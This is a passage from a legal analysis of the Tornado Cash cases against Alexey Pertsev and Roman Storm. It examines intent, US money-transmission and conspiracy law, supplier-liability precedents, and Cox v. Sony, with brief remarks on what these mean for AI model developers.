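In May 2020, Pertsev and his colleagues could still decide whether anyone would keep control of the pools, but they had only general warnings and nine months of experience to go on. In April 2022, they knew about the Axie Infinity theft but could no longer stop the pools from accepting the stolen Ether.

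De Boer, Pertsev's appeal lawyer, criticised the trial judges for not explaining this relationship between knowledge and acts. She asked in her commentary on the verdict, *#362 Tornado Cash* (Hertoghs advocaten, 2024), what Pertsev could have done at the time of the transactions. She also doubted that the criminal use of mixers was common knowledge in 2019, arguing that an official indicator of laundering is not automatically something everybody knows.

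Her point about common knowledge is less persuasive for Pertsev than for an ordinary computer user. Someone who spends months building a privacy tool for cryptocurrency probably knows how people have used similar ones. But the warnings showed only that criminals used mixers, not that they would supply a large part of the money in this one. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if they could show how much stolen Ether had reached the pools by May 2020 and what Pertsev knew about it then.

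What the developer learned later can help establish intent only for his later acts. If he kept improving the relayer software while knowing that thieves used it, he could have accepted the risk of helping to conceal the next theft. However, that knowledge cannot establish intent for the pools he had finished two years earlier.

Later conduct can be indirect evidence of an earlier attitude. The judges found that Pertsev never wanted to dissociate himself from Tornado Cash. Someone who continues with a project after hearing of repeated thefts may well have been willing to accept thefts from the beginning. That inference is reasonable but far from certain, because people also become more committed to a project after spending years on it.

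### Knowing about a particular theft

The Dutch offence covers money from any crime, so prosecutors need not prove that a launderer knew who stole it or how. Bijzonderstrafrecht.nl's *Gerechtshof Amsterdam 14 april 2025, ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:973* reported that in April 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a finding that a man had accepted the risk that €449,610 came from crime. Similarly, a dealer who buys a gold watch from a stranger without asking questions can accept the risk that it is stolen, even if he doesn't know about the burglary.

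The dealer at least knows that he is buying a watch, whereas Pertsev did not have to approve deposits or even know about them, because the pools accepted them automatically. De Boer therefore questioned whether general knowledge about mixers could establish intent for the particular transactions in the indictment, which she thought he probably knew nothing about.

Requiring proof that a developer knew about every deposit would go too far, because it would protect a developer who automated the system and arranged not to look. Conditional intent exists partly to deal with people who avoid finding out. But the less a developer knew about individual deposits, the more a conviction depends on the criminal share of all deposits, and the more carefully a court should establish what he knew about that share and when.

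The trial judges held that the significant chance extended to all the Ether in the indictment, but their main reasoning did not go through the 36 hacks one by one. If the appeal judges do so, they may find that Pertsev knew about some thefts before the Ether arrived and about others only afterwards. The evidence is strongest for the Axie Infinity theft, which involved at least 1,751 deposits over about six weeks. The founders knew of that theft before the Ether arrived, and the thieves used relayers to withdraw some of it. Prosecutors would still have to identify what Pertsev did, after he learned of the theft, that helped to conceal the money.

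## Running a money transmitting business without holding money

A jury convicted Roman Storm on one count, conspiracy to violate section 1960 of the US federal criminal code, which concerns running a business that moves money for the public. *Cryptocurrency Victory Amid a Shifting Political Environment* (2025), a note on the verdict by the law firm Venable, places the conviction under section 371, the general federal conspiracy law. Prosecutors therefore had to prove that Storm agreed with others to run such a business, but not that he had concealed anyone's money. The maximum sentence is five years.

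### Three meanings of "unlicensed"

The statute prohibits knowingly running, managing, supervising or owning any part of an unlicensed money transmitting business. Money transmitting includes "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means", as Judge Park quoted from the statute in *United States v. Goklu* (2026), a bitcoin dealer's appeal.

A court therefore has to ask whether the business transfers funds and, separately, whether the defendant ran or owned part of it. The owner of a chain of remittance shops can be guilty without handling customers' cash.

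"Unlicensed" has a wider meaning in the statute than in ordinary speech. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* (2025) sets out three alternatives, any one of which is enough:

| Provision | What makes the business "unlicensed" | In Storm's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1960(b)(1)(A) | It lacks a licence that state law requires | Prosecutors did not charge it |
| 1960(b)(1)(B) | It has not registered with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) as federal rules require | Prosecutors charged it in 2023 and dropped it before trial |
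| 1960(b)(1)(C) | It moves money that the defendant knows comes from crime, or that someone intends to use for unlawful activity | Prosecutors took it to trial |

Published accounts disagree about what the jury decided. Money Laundering News, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, wrote that the jury convicted Storm for deciding not to register Tornado Cash and did not need to find any ties to illicit funds. The verdict form in *United States of America v. Roman Storm* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) does not resolve the disagreement, because Count Two has boxes for guilty and not guilty but names no subsection.

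The prosecutors' letter of 15 May 2025 settles the question. In it, US Attorney Jay Clayton told the court that he would not pursue the failure to register but would pursue the claim that Storm knew Tornado Cash was moving criminal money, according to Axios' *Tornado Cash developer prosecution proceeds* (2025). In a phone conference soon afterwards, prosecutors told Judge Katherine Polk Failla that "the word license doesn't apply here" and that the jury would get no instruction on licensing, according to notes in L33tz's *Failla: Custody Issue Not Important To Storm's Defense*. The DeFi Education Fund's *U.S. v. Storm* (2026) also puts the conviction under 1960(b)(1)(C), so the Ballard Spahr account is wrong on this point.

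A registration offence can involve clean money, but prosecutors relied on the part of section 1960(b)(1)(C) that covers funds "known to the defendant to have been derived from a criminal offense". This knowledge requirement is stricter than Dutch conditional intent, which requires only that a person accept a considerable chance that the money came from crime. American juries may treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but suspicion alone is not enough.

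According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted Of Knowingly Transmitting Criminal Proceeds*, Storm personally knew of many cases of criminals using the mixer, involving more than $1 billion. He also kept the service going after the FBI had publicly blamed Lazarus for the Ronin hack, also called the Axie Infinity theft. His lawyers argue that prosecutors never proved he knew about criminal funds before Tornado Cash transmitted them. That objection may work for thefts he heard of afterwards, but it is much less persuasive for the Ronin money, which kept arriving for about a month after the FBI's announcement.

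### A licensing offence without a licence

Prosecutors dropped the allegation of failure to register, so they no longer had to prove that Tornado Cash needed to register, but the remaining charge was odd. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center asked how Storm could be "unlicensed" because of conduct that no state or federal agency licenses. Before the trial, Failla warned prosecutors that they were walking "a really fine line" and spoke of the "craziness of what the charge looks like", according to L33tz's *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*.

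The answer to Van Valkenburgh's question is that Congress can give a term a special definition, and it defined an "unlicensed" business to include one that knowingly moves criminal money. The label is misleading, but people can still learn from the definition what they may not do.

In their acquittal motion, Storm's lawyers make the more technical argument that 1960(b)(1)(C) covers only businesses that have registered with the federal government. On this reading, Congress used the registration rules to catch unregistered businesses and added a separate rule for registered ones that knowingly handle dirty money.

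Prosecutors replied that limiting 1960(b)(1)(C) to registered businesses would be absurd, because a business could then move unlimited criminal money as long as it also failed to register. That is an exaggeration, since a business that ignores a duty to register already violates 1960(b)(1)(B), which carries the same maximum sentence. The limit would instead leave a gap for businesses that have no duty to register but knowingly move criminal money, which may well describe Tornado Cash. The prosecutors still have the better reading, because nothing in the text of 1960(b)(1)(C) limits it to registered businesses.

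They still had to show that Tornado Cash was a money transmitting business in the first place, since all three alternatives require one.

### Transfer without custody

FinCEN's regulations describe money transmission as accepting value from one person and sending it to another person or place. In May 2019 guidance, FinCEN applied this definition to mixers. It treated someone who accepts cryptocurrency and sends it on anonymously as a money transmitter, but not someone who only supplies software that users run to do this themselves. For digital wallets, one factor was whether the provider had "total independent control" over the customer's funds. Many cryptocurrency developers concluded that they did not have to register if they never held customers' money.

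Some FinCEN officials seem to have agreed. Senior staff told New York prosecutors that Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin mixer, was probably not a money services business if it did not hold its users' private keys. Prosecutors in Storm's case said they had never asked FinCEN for an opinion on Tornado Cash.

Failla rejected the custody argument in September 2024, when she refused to dismiss the case. According to L33tz, she held that "a control requirement is not in the statute" and that the wallet test in FinCEN's guidance did not apply to mixers. Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* summarises her standard as requiring only that the defendant played some role in facilitating and transferring funds.

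Both sides had offered the judge everyday comparisons. The Blockchain Association (2024), an industry group supporting Storm, wrote that a delivery driver transfers food because he takes it from the restaurant and hands it over, while somebody who drives a hungry friend to the restaurant and back transports the friend but does not transfer the food. Prosecutors replied that a USB cable transfers data and a frying pan transfers heat, though neither controls what it transfers.

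The frying pan example shows that "transfer" does not always imply control. But it also shows a gap in the prosecutors' argument, since the company that made the pan is not the one heating the dinner. The comparison with a lift to the restaurant has a different problem, because the friend keeps hold of her own meal, whereas a Tornado Cash user sends her Ether to a pool, leaves it there among other people's deposits and has the pool pay it to a new address. The funds clearly move, and the dispute is over who moves them.

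Two days before the hearing on Storm's acquittal motion, the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Failla, decided *Goklu*. Mustafa Goklu exchanged bitcoin for cash. At one meeting, an undercover agent sent about $5,000 in bitcoin to Goklu's wallet and received $4,620 in cash. Goklu argued that this was a purchase, not a transfer to another person or place. Park disagreed, because the agent's money had moved from a cryptocurrency wallet to his hand as cash.

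Under *Goklu*, a business can transmit money even if it returns the value to the same customer in a different place. This undermines the version of Storm's defence that relies on users owning their money throughout, as Anna does in the earlier example when she sends 100 Ether from her old address to her new one.

But Goklu took the agent's bitcoin into his own wallet, so the judges didn't need to decide whether custody is necessary. They held that a business that meets FinCEN's definition also falls under section 1960, which leaves open whether a business outside that definition can fall under it too. They also declined simply to import FinCEN's definition into the criminal statute. That is consistent with Failla's approach but doesn't confirm her answer on custody.

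Even Coin Center, which supports Storm, saw some merit in treating the definitions separately. In *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss*, it counted roughly four definitions across the statutes, the regulations and FinCEN's guidance. Coin Center thought Failla should have dismissed the failure-to-register charge because the regulations were too ambiguous, but conceded that the charge of knowingly moving criminal funds might survive because it did not depend on those regulations.

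After prosecutors dropped the failure-to-register allegation, Failla barred Storm from bringing up FinCEN at trial. This was consistent with her view of the statute, but it kept the regulator's 2019 guidance from the jury. Storm's lawyers argue that he had no reason to think Tornado Cash was a money transmitting business, and that prosecutors presented no evidence that he knew it was one. The wording of 1960(b)(1)(C) expressly requires only that a defendant know the money is stolen, not that he know how the law classifies the business that moves it. If an appeals court decides that Storm also had to know the classification, the missing guidance would become important.

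### Deposits, withdrawals and relayers

The defence says that when a user makes a deposit, the website only reads information from the blockchain and the user's wallet writes the transaction. Prosecutors told Failla that the website gives the wallet its instructions, and that this makes the wallet "an instrumentality of Tornado Cash". By that logic, almost any website that prepares a payment for a customer to approve would be making the payment.

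The prosecutors' account of withdrawals is more convincing, because a relayer can submit the transaction instead of the user's wallet. Their November 2025 brief claimed that withdrawals were "performed exclusively by Tornado Cash, not the user's wallet". This is too broad, because relayers are optional, but it fairly describes what happens when Anna uses one, provided the relayer counts as part of Tornado Cash.

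Outsiders ran the relayers, so prosecutors had to connect them to the founders. Assistant US Attorney Ben Arad called a relayer "part of the cohort operating Tornado Cash". This has some basis, since the founders had written the relayer software and helped set up the official list, and a courier company delivers parcels even if all its drivers are self-employed. But a courier company can tell a driver not to collect a parcel, and nobody has shown that the founders could stop a relayer from serving a particular thief.

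At the April 2026 hearing, Arad described a man who, for a fee, emails someone else to wire money to a bank account. L33tz's *Acquittal For Storm?* reports that Arad said this man is plainly transmitting money, although he only writes an email. The example shows that a person can transmit money without holding it. But the man arranges each payment, which the founders did not do. Anna chose the amount, the time and the address herself.

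### Investors, revenue and safeguards

Prosecutors had plenty of evidence that the founders were running a business. The indictment, quoted in *Tornado Cash Charges Set Stage For Clash Over 'Control'* (Keely, 2023), accused them of having "developed, marketed, and operated" the mixer. The law firm Cravath (2023) noted that the original indictment dated this conspiracy from at least March 2022 to 8 August 2022. The founders launched the pools in 2019 and gave up control of them in 2020, so the dates point to the later business rather than the original publication.

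The founders' company, PepperSec, had venture capital investors, including Dragonfly. PepperSec paid Infura, a hosting service that connects applications to Ethereum, to support the website. The U.S. Department of Justice says Storm and his co-founders promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million in profits.

Much of the argument about money concerned the founders' TORN tokens. Relayers had to lock up TORN to be listed on the early 2022 relayer registry. Baydakova's *No Acquittal For Storm Today* reports that Arad said this requirement increased demand for the token and made the business more profitable. Storm's lawyer Brian Klein replied that Storm never earned relayer fees and that the registry only made the tool more decentralised.

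Even if Klein is right about the fees, the prosecutors' point could still stand, because a founder who holds tokens can profit when their price rises, just as a shareholder can profit without receiving a dividend. The tokens are good evidence of a business, but they do not show that the business transferred anyone's money.

Prosecutors also used private messages to challenge the claim that Tornado Cash ran itself. In them, the founders discussed changes that undermined its decentralisation and their supposed inability to keep criminals out. According to DL News' *Prosecutors continue to pursue Roman Storm despite DOJ guidance*, the prosecutors concluded in a 113-page brief that the founders had controlled "most aspects of Tornado Cash". The founders probably did control the website and the company, but not the pools.

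A similar confusion affected the evidence about BitMart, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost about $200 million to thieves in 2021. Its lawyer asked Storm to help recover the money, and he said he could not. Prosecutors called this a lie because, they argued, he controlled the protocol "as a whole". Storm's answer was correct, since controlling a website does not let anyone take coins back from a pool.

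Prosecution witness Philip Werlau testified that the founders could have required users of the website to register and kept a separate database linking deposits to withdrawals. The database would have ended the privacy the mixer existed to provide, and a thief could have avoided both measures by using the pools directly. The founders did add the sanctions screen, using a list from Chainalysis, but prosecutors dismissed it as "window dressing".

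Before the trial, Failla said that Storm had no legal duty to identify his customers and that she was "troubled" by the idea of convicting him for not doing so. The defence quoted her remark in its motion (L33tz, *Roman Storm Files Motion For Acquittal On All Counts*). The evidence could still have a legitimate use. If the founders were able to add a registration page, they managed the website, and section 1960 applies to people who manage a business. But it would be unfair to treat the missing page itself as the crime.

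### The judge's questions in April 2026

On an acquittal motion, Failla must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational juror could have convicted, so it is hard for Storm to win by arguing about the meaning of a private message. He has a better chance on questions of law, and Failla has called the section 1960 count "perhaps the most interesting" of them.

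Much of the hearing on 9 April concerned whether the case belonged in New York, because Storm lives in Washington state. Prosecutors had to show that the founders had made their agreement in the Southern District of New York, or that one of them had done something there to further it. They pointed to the Infura payments, messages to an investor and the exchange with BitMart's New York lawyer. The defence replied that Infura had received either cryptocurrency or money sent to a bank in Buffalo, outside the district, and that the investor's phone was outside Manhattan about half the time.

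This dispute again concerned what the business was. Klein argued that paying to support the website could not further a crime because users did not need the website to reach the pools. Failla asked whether the website had to be essential and pointed out that most people had used it.

Failla then tried to find out what the crime was. Arad agreed that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime. When she asked about merely maintaining it, he appeared to say that this was a crime, according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*. He argued that honest users' deposits help hide stolen ones, so serving honest users also helps thieves, but Failla told him he had been doing better before he started talking.

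Arad was right about how a mixer works, but his argument is too broad. It would make every improvement criminal, and would even suggest that Tyler Almeida was assisting Lazarus when he donated to Ukraine through a pool.

Failla compared the founders' updates to Microsoft changing the look of Windows, which may please criminals and everyone else. She doubted that such improvements could matter. The relayer registry is a harder case than a new background colour because it made withdrawals more private, which Arad said was "very helpful to criminals", although honest users wanted the same thing.

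She also asked when criminal liability had begun. Arad answered that every step Storm took to further the service was a criminal act, and that he could have avoided liability by leaving. Klein asked how anyone could have known when to leave, given that criminal funds made up at most 15% of the total over the charged period. The Dutch court had put the share at almost 30%. The section 1960 count does not depend on either figure, because 1960(b)(1)(C) sets no minimum share of criminal funds.

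Section 1960 suggests a clearer answer than Arad's. A money changer who learns that a regular customer sells drugs, and keeps changing his money, breaks the law by continuing to run the shop, even if he does nothing to improve it. If Tornado Cash was a money transmitting business, Storm could similarly have become liable when he kept running it with others, knowing that it was moving stolen funds. Failla said she was "concerned" by a theory based on merely keeping the business running, but section 1960 comes close to punishing that. The comparison breaks down because Storm couldn't turn thieves away and keep his honest customers, as a money changer can. He could only leave, and the pools would have kept paying thieves without him.

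Failla warned the lawyers not to read too much into her questions.

### The line between operating and writing

The conviction rests on a distinction between operating a money transmitting business and writing code. Failla relied on a similar distinction in 2024, when she refused to accept that prosecutors were pursuing Storm "merely for writing code" (quoted in Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder*). Steptoe likewise thought the Justice Department might treat developers differently if they were less involved with their software after launch.

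On this view, somebody who publishes a mixer and has no further involvement has not committed the offence, even if thieves use it for years. That is more favourable to publishers than the Dutch court's reasoning, under which the design of the pools could make Pertsev responsible for what they concealed. It also limits the value of the conviction as a precedent for AI. Uploading model weights does not transfer anyone's funds, so section 1960 would not apply. A prosecutor would need another law that regulates a business, and such a law would be easier to use against a company that sells hosted access to a model than against one that only publishes files.

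Critics reply that the distinction disappears if a website that leads to autonomous code is enough to count as a business. Money Laundering News asked whether someone can "operate" a business he designed to be outside his operational control. According to yyctrader, Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, an industry group, warned after the April hearing that the prosecution's theory could turn lawful work into a crime once enough criminals used a tool.

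Suppose a volunteer puts up a copy of the Tornado Cash website, and a wallet company adds a button for private transfers through the same pools. Both know from the news that the pools receive stolen Ether. The volunteer earns nothing and probably isn't running a business. The wallet company has customers and revenue, and its button sends instructions to their wallets just as the founders' website did. On the prosecutors' theory, the company might be transmitting criminal money even though it wrote none of the pools' code.

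The critics are therefore right that the line is unclear, although it has not disappeared. The requirement that a defendant run a business protects hobbyists and developers who leave a project, but it gives little protection to a company that makes published code easy to use. Many people cannot use code without a usable interface. A court could draw a firmer line by holding a business liable only if it carries out some step of the transfer itself, as a relayer does when it submits a withdrawal. Failla's standard does not clearly require that, because playing some role in facilitating and transferring funds is enough.

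## Agreement, knowledge and purpose in the undecided charges against Storm

The jury that convicted Roman Storm over the money transmitting business could not agree on whether he had also conspired to launder money or to violate sanctions. DL News reported that each of those charges carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with five for the conviction. To convict him over the business, the jury only had to find that Storm agreed to run it knowing it was moving criminal money. On the undecided charges, prosecutors have to prove that he agreed to launder the money or to serve a sanctioned group.

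Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) described the question at trial as whether developers can be criminally liable for what third parties do with their software. A conspiracy charge is narrower, because the law punishes a conspirator for his own agreement. The thieves' crimes therefore matter mainly as evidence of what the founders had agreed to do.

### What the founders must have agreed to do

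The laundering charge comes from section 1956 of the federal criminal code. Under the relevant part of that section, a person launders money if he conducts a financial transaction with the proceeds of certain crimes, including hacking, while knowing that the money came from crime and that the transaction is designed to hide facts such as the money's source or owner. Conspiring to do this is itself a crime, and the Supreme Court held in *Whitfield v. United States* (2005) that prosecutors need not prove that anyone took a step to carry out the agreement.

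The word "designed" makes the American offence narrower than the Dutch one, which the Court of East Brabant defined by its effect. In *Cuellar v. United States* (2008), police found about $81,000 under the floor of a car heading for Mexico. The Supreme Court overturned the driver's conviction under a neighbouring provision with the same wording. It held that hiding money during a journey does not prove that the purpose of the journey was to conceal where the money came from. A thief who sends stolen Ether through a pool clearly intends to conceal its source, but prosecutors must show that Storm knew this and agreed to take part.

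It is less clear whose transactions Storm would have been agreeing to. Under *Ocasio v. United States* (2016), conspirators must intend that some member of the conspiracy commit the crime. If the thieves were members, their deposits and withdrawals could be the laundering, but prosecutors would need evidence of an understanding between the thieves and Storm. If only the founders were members, at least one founder must have planned to conduct the transactions. Prosecutors would then have to argue, as they did about money transmission, that the website and the relayers made the founders participants in the transfers. The statute's definition of "conducts" supports that argument because it includes participating in starting or finishing a transaction. But if a thief contacted a pool directly, without using the website or a relayer, a founder who took no action at the time did not participate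 in any ordinary sense.

The sanctions charge concerns the Lazarus Group, which the Treasury sanctioned in September 2019. Americans may not provide funds, goods or services to a sanctioned group. *Van Loon* does not resolve this charge, because that case was about the sanctions on Tornado Cash itself. Storm can still use Judge Willett's argument that an immutable pool does not provide a service, but prosecutors can answer that the website and the relayer system provided one.

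OFAC can fine a company that served a sanctioned customer by mistake, but a criminal conviction under IEEPA requires that the defendant acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that he knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he did not know which rule he was breaking. The Supreme Court gave the word that meaning in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about an unlicensed gun dealer. If Storm honestly believed that he could lawfully maintain a mixer that Lazarus was using, he is not guilty of the sanctions charge, even if the belief was unreasonable, but the same belief would not be a defence to the laundering charge.

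| | Conspiracy to launder money | Conspiracy to violate sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| What the members must agree to do | Conduct transactions that are meant to hide criminal money | Provide a service to the Lazarus Group |
| What Storm must have known about the facts | The money came from crime, and the transactions were meant to hide that | Lazarus was using the service |
| What Storm must have known about the law | Nothing | Serving Lazarus was unlawful |

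### Sugar and morphine

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court considered when a supplier joins his customers' crime. Traders around Utica, New York, had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers, and some of the traders probably knew what their goods were for. The Court still held that they were not conspirators, because the evidence did not show that they knew the distillers were conspiring with one another.

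In the appeals court below, Judge Learned Hand had reasoned more broadly that a seller does not join a crime merely by carrying on an ordinary business knowing that some customers are criminals. The seller must promote their venture himself, "make it his own, have a stake in its outcome".

Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld a supplier's conspiracy conviction. A mail-order drug company in Buffalo sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a small South Carolina town. The federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that convicted doctors were among its customers, and that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The company was eventually selling Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times the average doctor's needs. It also offered discounts on large orders.

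The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction. It distinguished morphine from sugar because the law restricts morphine sales, which gives sellers more reason to notice a suspicious order. Knowing about Tate's crimes was not enough by itself, but the company had also encouraged large orders over a long period and profited from them, which Justice Wiley Rutledge called "informed and interested cooperation, stimulation, instigation". But he warned that the evidence of knowledge must be clear and that courts must not establish a conspiracy by "piling inference upon inference".

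In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeals court set out the usual signs that a supplier intends to help his customers commit crimes. Lauria owned a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. A jury may infer intent if the supplier charges criminals inflated prices, if his product has no lawful use, or if criminals account for an unusually high share of his business. None of these signs applied to Lauria, and he went free. The court suggested that knowledge alone might be enough if the customers were planning a serious felony. The ruling does not bind federal courts, but its list is useful for considering the charges against Storm.

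Tornado Cash falls somewhere between sugar and morphine, because people could lawfully make and use a mixer but criminals supplied a substantial share of the money. Even the lowest estimate of that share, the 10% of volume that L33tz reported, is high for an ordinary business, although on every estimate most of the money had no proven link to crime.

Like Tate's orders, the Ether from the Axie Infinity theft was far too much for a normal customer and kept coming after an official warning. But the drug company could have refused Tate and kept selling to other doctors, a choice Storm and his co-founders did not have with the pools.

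The drug company also dealt with Tate by name for years, which allowed the jury to infer an understanding between them. According to the DeFi Education Fund, Storm's lawyers argued that prosecutors had not shown any agreement between him and the criminals. Prosecutors can avoid that problem by relying on an agreement among the founders alone, but they would still have to prove that the founders wanted the laundering to happen. The supplier cases show why knowing about it may not be enough.

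### Messages, T-shirts and money

The original indictment misattributed a message about the Axie Infinity theft that once looked like strong evidence of that purpose. It alleged that Alexey Pertsev had written to Storm and Roman Semenov to ask "how one goes about cashing out 600 mil". According to chat logs described by The Rage, a reporter had written the message in a Telegram group that Pertsev shared with journalists, and Pertsev had forwarded it. The defence blamed the prosecutors' method of extracting the chats, which did not show who had written forwarded messages. Molly White, who writes a newsletter on cryptocurrency, reported that the message came from a CoinDesk journalist researching the theft and that prosecutors partly admitted their mistake.

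MLex's *Superseding indictment filed in Tornado Cash co-founder's US case* (2024) reported that prosecutors had filed a new indictment in November 2024 with the same charges but without the factual allegations. The charging document therefore no longer contained the quotation by the time of the trial. The message also proves much less when attributed to its real author. It helps to show that the founders knew of the theft and of the press interest in how the thieves would cash out, but not that any founder wanted to help them.

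In his opening statement, prosecutor Kevin Mosley told the jury that Storm had created Tornado Cash mainly to enrich himself, even if that meant laundering "dirty money". Prosecutors also showed jurors Tornado Cash T-shirts with a picture of a washing machine. According to Blockworks, Storm's lawyer David Patton answered that the shirts were a joke and that many other messages showed Storm was not celebrating the hackers. The shirts are reasonable evidence that the founders knew about the mixer's reputation, but poor evidence that they agreed to launder money, because people who work on privacy tools hear that accusation often enough to joke about it.

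Storm's income is more important, because Judge Hand and the Supreme Court both treated a stake in the crime as a sign of joining it. Patton argued that Storm had no such stake, because the founders took no cut of the laundered money and the TORN tokens that Storm sold lost value when reports of criminal use appeared. If so, Storm had a financial reason to want thieves to stay away.

The argument has some force, but it assumes that bad publicity outweighed any benefit from criminal use, such as extra demand for TORN from relayers. Large deposits also made other users harder to trace, which could attract honest customers. Prosecutors could test the assumption by comparing TORN's price with criminal deposits over time. A general interest in the project's success would still be weaker evidence than a fee for each laundering job.

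Prosecutors also called Shakeeb Ahmed, a convicted hacker whom the authorities brought from a jail in West Virginia. A hacker can explain to a jury why thieves use a mixer, but Ahmed's testimony would be evidence of a conspiracy with Storm only if it showed some understanding between them. Jurors also had to consider that he might hope for leniency. *After Tornado Cash Trial Roman Storm 59 page Motion for Acquittal* (Lee, 2026) reports that a court ended his sentence as "time served" about two weeks after the verdict.

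Judge Failla kept the jury from seeing private messages in which Storm expressed remorse over the misuse of Tornado Cash, ruling that they were too self-serving and not material to his intent or conduct, CoinGeek reported. Courts are generally cautious about such statements because a defendant can write them to protect himself. But prosecutors could still quote Storm's damaging messages, so the jury saw only part of his attitude. His remorse would have supported the prosecution's claim that he knew about the misuse but weakened its claim that he wanted it.

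### The sanctions screen

The website's screening tool matters most to the sanctions charge. Tornado Cash announced it the day after the FBI blamed Lazarus for the Axie Infinity theft and OFAC added an Ethereum address holding the stolen money to Lazarus's entry on the sanctions list.

The timing helps prosecutors prove wilfulness. A person who blocks a sanctioned address probably knows that serving its owner is illegal. Prosecutors could also argue that the founders only wanted to look compliant while Lazarus kept using the service.

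The defence can use the same facts to argue that the founders did not agree to serve Lazarus. The government had listed only one address for the theft, and within a day of the listing the founders blocked it on the part of Tornado Cash that they could still change. A founder who wanted the group's business would have had no reason to block the address, unless he expected the block to fail and wanted credit for it anyway.

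What the founders did after the screen failed is a better measure of their purpose. If they could see stolen Ether moving from the blocked address through intermediate addresses to the pools, they could have added those addresses to the website's filter. Declining to do so would suggest indifference, and perhaps more if they had discussed it and decided to let the deposits continue. But tracing hundreds of new addresses would have been an endless task. Storm's lawyers argue in their acquittal motion, quoted by the DeFi Education Fund, that failing to prevent a bad act "is not the same as an agreement to assist it".

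### Serving everyone alike

That argument draws support from two recent Supreme Court cases about companies whose customers did harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of Nawras Alassaf, who died in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies had aided terrorism by letting the group's supporters post and recruit, and by recommending their content. The law allowed victims to sue anyone who knowingly gave substantial assistance to such an attack.

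The justices unanimously ruled for the companies, even though they assumed the companies knew the group was using their platforms. Aiding requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. The platforms had treated the terrorists like any other users, in a relationship that Justice Clarence Thomas called "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent". He added that a company generally has no duty to cut off customers just because it learns they are using its service for illegal purposes.

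Storm can say much the same about Tornado Cash, which worked the same way for donors and thieves. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the pools directly concealed the Axie Infinity money, while Alassaf's family could not connect the platforms closely to the nightclub attack. Thomas also left room for liability when a supplier provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods, citing *Direct Sales* as an example. Prosecutors could argue that a tool for concealing money is closer to Tate's morphine than to a social network.

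The Supreme Court decided the second case, *Cox v. Sony*, on 25 March 2026, while Storm's acquittal motion was pending. Music companies had sued the internet provider Cox Communications because its subscribers were sharing pirated songs. Over about two years, a monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying subscribers' connections, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the piracy.

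All nine justices ruled for Cox, seven of them joining Thomas's opinion. He held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) explained that a copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, neither of which Cox had done.

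Thomas wrote that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. The opinion seemingly rejected an established test that held a company liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it, according to Tyler Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026).

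Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not with Thomas's reasoning. She relied on ordinary aiding-and-abetting law and on *Taamneh* (Knobbe Martens, *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, 2026). Her approach is closer to criminal law than Thomas's, because courts have long used the same basic concept of aiding and abetting in both civil and criminal cases.

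### Why *Cox* may not help Storm

In April 2026, Storm's lawyers told Failla that the Cox ruling could have implications for Storm's case, The Block reported. A criminal conviction ordinarily requires at least as guilty a state of mind as a civil judgment, so if knowing about 163,148 alleged infringements did not make Cox liable for damages, knowing about hacks should not be enough to convict a developer.

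In a letter quoted by Lee, prosecutors replied on 7 April that the decision was "inapposite" because Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance to the conduct at issue in Cox". The facts do differ, because Cox prohibited infringement in its contracts, warned subscribers, suspended their service and closed some accounts. It also sold general internet access, while Tornado Cash existed to break the trail of payments. Prosecutors told the jury that when the defence talked about privacy, it really meant "hiding money for criminals". If they can prove that the founders designed or promoted Tornado Cash for that purpose, even Thomas's test would not help Storm.

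But under Thomas's test, a provider does not become liable merely by doing too little, so Cox's win did not depend on how good its enforcement was. The measures it took mattered as evidence that it had not encouraged piracy. The same test would give the jury little reason to convict Storm for the missing identity checks. His mixer also had too many honest users to count as tailored to laundering, in the narrow sense of having no other real use.

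A stronger reason *Cox* does not govern the case is that it interprets copyright law. Congress wrote separate rules for laundering, sanctions and money transmission, and under section 1960, knowingly transmitting criminal money is enough for liability. *Cox* therefore does little to help Storm challenge his conviction, but it may help more on the two undecided charges, where prosecutors must prove what he agreed and intended to do. Even there, someone who joined an agreement to commit the crime can be guilty without encouraging outsiders or selling them a specialised tool.

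Knobbe Martens thought *Cox* could also affect generative AI services. Under the copyright test in *Cox*, a company that releases a general-purpose model with a warning against misuse would be in much the same position as Cox. The developer of a model trained and advertised specifically for copying protected songs could be liable on both grounds, even if it never met any users.

### What a deadlocked jury shows

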